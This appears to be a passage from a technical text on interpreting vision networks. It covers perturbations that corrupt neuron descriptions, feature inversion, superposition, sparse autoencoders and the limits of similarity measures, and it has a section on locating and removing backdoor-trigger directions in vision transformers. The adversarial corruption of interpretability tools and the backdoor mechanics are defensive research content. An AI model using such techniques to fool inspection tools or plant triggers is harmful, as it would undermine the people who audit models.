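Some programs describe a unit's activations in words. Network Dissection marks the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with regions labelled by people or another network. If the marked regions cover 100 pixels, the regions labelled "bus" cover 120, and they share 60, the score for "bus" is the shared area divided by the total area covered, or $60/160\approx0.38$. The label with the highest score becomes the unit's description. MILAN uses a captioning network to describe the regions in a phrase.

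In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) changed only the images used to describe a network's units. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 out of 255. This noise is too faint to notice, but it changed MILAN's descriptions of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. In the layer where MILAN reached 28%, the noise changed Network Dissection's descriptions of only about 6% of units.

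Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. For each image, the researchers searched for a faint pattern that lowered the unit's activation where its current concept appeared and raised it where another concept appeared. By altering less than 10% of the images, they changed the descriptions of more than 80% of units. One unit's description changed from buses to beds. Other descriptions changed much less, such as from "vehicle windows" to "car windows".

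These programs work reliably only if images that look the same produce similar activations. Adversarial training, which should make those activations more similar, helped somewhat. With pixel changes of up to 2 out of 255, it reduced the attack's success rate on one layer of a ResNet50 from 75% to 41%, but with changes of up to 6, the rate was still 88%.

### From features back to an image

Feature inversion starts from a complete feature vector and looks for an image that produces it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, solve

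$$\min_x\ C\,\frac{\lVert h(x)-h_0\rVert^2}{\lVert h_0\rVert^2}+R(x),$$

where $h_0$ holds the features of the original photograph, $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. Sabour and colleagues used much the same search to give one photograph the features of another. They required the result to stay close to a chosen starting image, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi require it to look natural.

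They found that several layers of image classifiers retain photographically accurate information, while deeper layers are less sensitive to changes in position and lighting. They even reconstructed images from the 1,000 numbers in one network's last layer. These reconstructions are good evidence about what the numbers contain, because a general preference for smooth images can't supply the shape of a particular monkey. If the monkey reappears, the information must have come from the features.

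The reconstruction is weaker evidence about what else has the same features. The red sock and the ripe tomato both have features (3, 1). If the penalty $R$ favours smooth, round objects, inversion returns a tomato and doesn't show that the sock has the same features. Treating the reconstruction as a picture of what the features mean relies on the feature-to-input claim. When Feather and colleagues searched without such a penalty, the images for late layers mostly looked like noise.

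### More cues than features

All these methods are harder to apply to single units under superposition, the packing of more cues than features that Gorton and Lewis proposed as a cause of adversarial images. Suppose two features have to represent three cues along these directions:

$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{round}=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad \text{shiny}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first feature is 1 for something red and −0.5 for something round or shiny, so no single word describes it. Round objects and shiny objects still have different feature vectors. But an object that is red, round and shiny has features (0, 0), the same as an object with none of these properties. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at a time.

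A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the cues. It is a separate small network that someone trains to rebuild the activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero:

$$\hat h=D\,\mathrm{TopK}_k(Eh).$$

The matrix $E$ produces the longer list, $\mathrm{TopK}_k$ keeps its $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and $D$ turns the result back into activations. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. If the rows of $E$ are the three directions in the example, a round object gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. With $k=1$, only the 1 for "round" remains, and $D$ multiplies it by the direction (−0.5, 0.87) to restore the original features.

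The autoencoder doesn't label the directions it finds, so people usually name them by inspecting the inputs that activate them most. *SALVE* also visualises the directions. Both methods rely on the feature-to-input claim, applied to one direction at a time. Autoencoders trained on identical data can also learn different sets of directions, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*.

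In one set of simulations where the true cues were known, autoencoders trained only on the activations recovered most of the cues when few enough were present at once. The simulated activations were designed to meet the method's assumptions, and nobody has a list of true cues for a real network.

### When the same content gets a low similarity score

Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures how similar each pair of inputs' features are within each network, then correlates the two lists of similarities. A high correlation suggests that inputs with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other, and people often take this as evidence that the networks represent the same things.

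Liu and colleagues prove that under superposition the score depends on how each network packs its cues into its features. Suppose that two networks both represent the same $n$ cues with $m$ features, along directions chosen at random and independently. Their score is then about

$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

With 1,000 cues and 100 features, this is 0.09, even though the two networks have exactly the same cues. If only five cues are present at a time, 100 features may well be enough to recover them without losing information, since that takes roughly $5\ln(1000/5)\approx26$ features, give or take a constant factor.

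The score can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two networks have 500 features each and represent 1,000 cues each, but share only half of their cues. The same calculation gives $0.5\cdot500/1{,}500\approx0.17$, nearly twice the score of the pair with identical cues. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations. They derived the same limit for another common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), and found much the same problem when using linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's.

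They then compared the image encoders DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one encoder's activations were easier to predict from the other's autoencoder codes than from the other's raw activations. This fits the theory, but the setup weakens the evidence. The autoencoders had already been trained to produce codes that predict the other encoder's activations, and the codes had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Real networks may also use similar directions, which would make the problem smaller than in the random case.

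Low scores can also occur without superposition. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons that represent a compass direction. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these four directions are 90 degrees apart.

If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of these inputs activates exactly one neuron, and the features of north and east have a cosine similarity of 0. If all four preferences are turned by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two neurons at about 0.71, one of which they share, so their similarity becomes $0.71^2\approx0.5$. A linear readout can recover every direction perfectly from either network, so the two do the same job equally well, but comparing their similarities would show a difference.

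Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, how similarly a network represented two rotations correlated strongly with where its neurons' preferences happened to fall (0.76), but the quality of the reconstructed images did not (0.03). Pairs of networks whose preferences were further apart had lower CKA scores (a correlation of −0.91).

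The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the circle. When each neuron responds to half of it, the similarity can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but by only 0.004 with 40. Training can bring the effect back by aligning many neurons or silencing most of them, so that a large layer behaves like one with four. The networks are equivalent only for tasks in which no direction is special. For example, treating upright letters differently from sideways ones can help a network recognise upright text.

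As with the rescaled models of Steck and colleagues, the similarity between two inputs' features is therefore partly a property of the particular network.

### Finding the direction of a backdoor

Looking inside a network has worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image classifiers with backdoors, which make the classifier assign any image containing an attacker's trigger to a class the attacker chose. They made pairs of images that differed only in the trigger. In each layer, they subtracted the activations for the clean image from those for the triggered one, then averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction for the trigger.

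They then tested whether the direction causes the misclassification. One test added it to the activations for clean images or subtracted it from those for triggered images. Another removed it from the weights. For a direction $r$ of length one, each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the network's shared activations becomes

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-r\,r^\top W.$$

If $r$ is (0, 1) and a layer would have written (4, 7), it now writes (4, 0).

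Removing the direction reduced the attack's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% in the 33 models where it had originally worked at least 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Removal clearly failed only against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, in models trained on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction at every position in the image caused 93.7% of clean images to be classified as the attacker's class. Subtracting it restored the correct label for only 53.8% of triggered images.

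The direction also helped locate the trigger inside the network. These transformers gather information from all parts of the image at one summary position, which the head uses. With a subtle trigger spread over the whole image, the direction began to have an effect there around the fifth or sixth of 12 layers. The effect generally began later with fixed, visible triggers, presumably because the network first had to combine evidence from different places.

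This isn't yet a practical defence, because a defender wouldn't know the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore tried a search that needs only the weights. It checks whether the early layers write unusually strongly in the direction that the head reads for one class. The search easily found two kinds of subtle trigger, gave borderline results for a third, and failed for visible patches.

### How far causal tests help

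Defenders of these methods can reply that causal tests avoid most of these problems. Researchers change a direction and observe the output, so they don't need to judge whether two inputs look alike. This works well for the stem-length problem. Changing the third feature of a tomato from 8 to 2 changes neither score, so the test correctly shows that the head doesn't use it. Removing a direction and testing on ordinary photographs also avoids the strange images that made visualisations unreliable.

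But a causal test shows only that a direction affects the output, not what it stands for. Suppose all the ripe tomatoes in a collection were photographed under a warm lamp. A researcher who looks for a "warm lamp" direction will find one close to redness, (1, 0). Adding it raises the score for "ripe", as predicted, even though "warm lamp" is the wrong name for it. A researcher could make the same mistake with the probes trained without horses. Their directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.62 with the standard ones, so removing either direction in a pair also removes about 38% of the other's squared length. Superposition makes such side effects hard to avoid, because directions that aren't at right angles can't be changed independently.

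The size and place of the change matter too. When Karayalçin and colleagues added the trigger direction only at the summary position, the network assigned 67.6% of clean images to the attacker's class, compared with 93.7% when they added it everywhere. A weak result may therefore mean the test was too narrow. A very large change can produce activations that no real input would produce and activate units that are normally inactive. The output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the network handles photographs.

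In the backdoor study, the direction's label was reliable because the paired images differed only in the trigger. Researchers can make such pairs for anything they can add to an image without changing the rest. Pairs that differ only in a horse are much harder to make, because removing the animal from a photograph also changes the grass behind it, the shadows and perhaps the rider.
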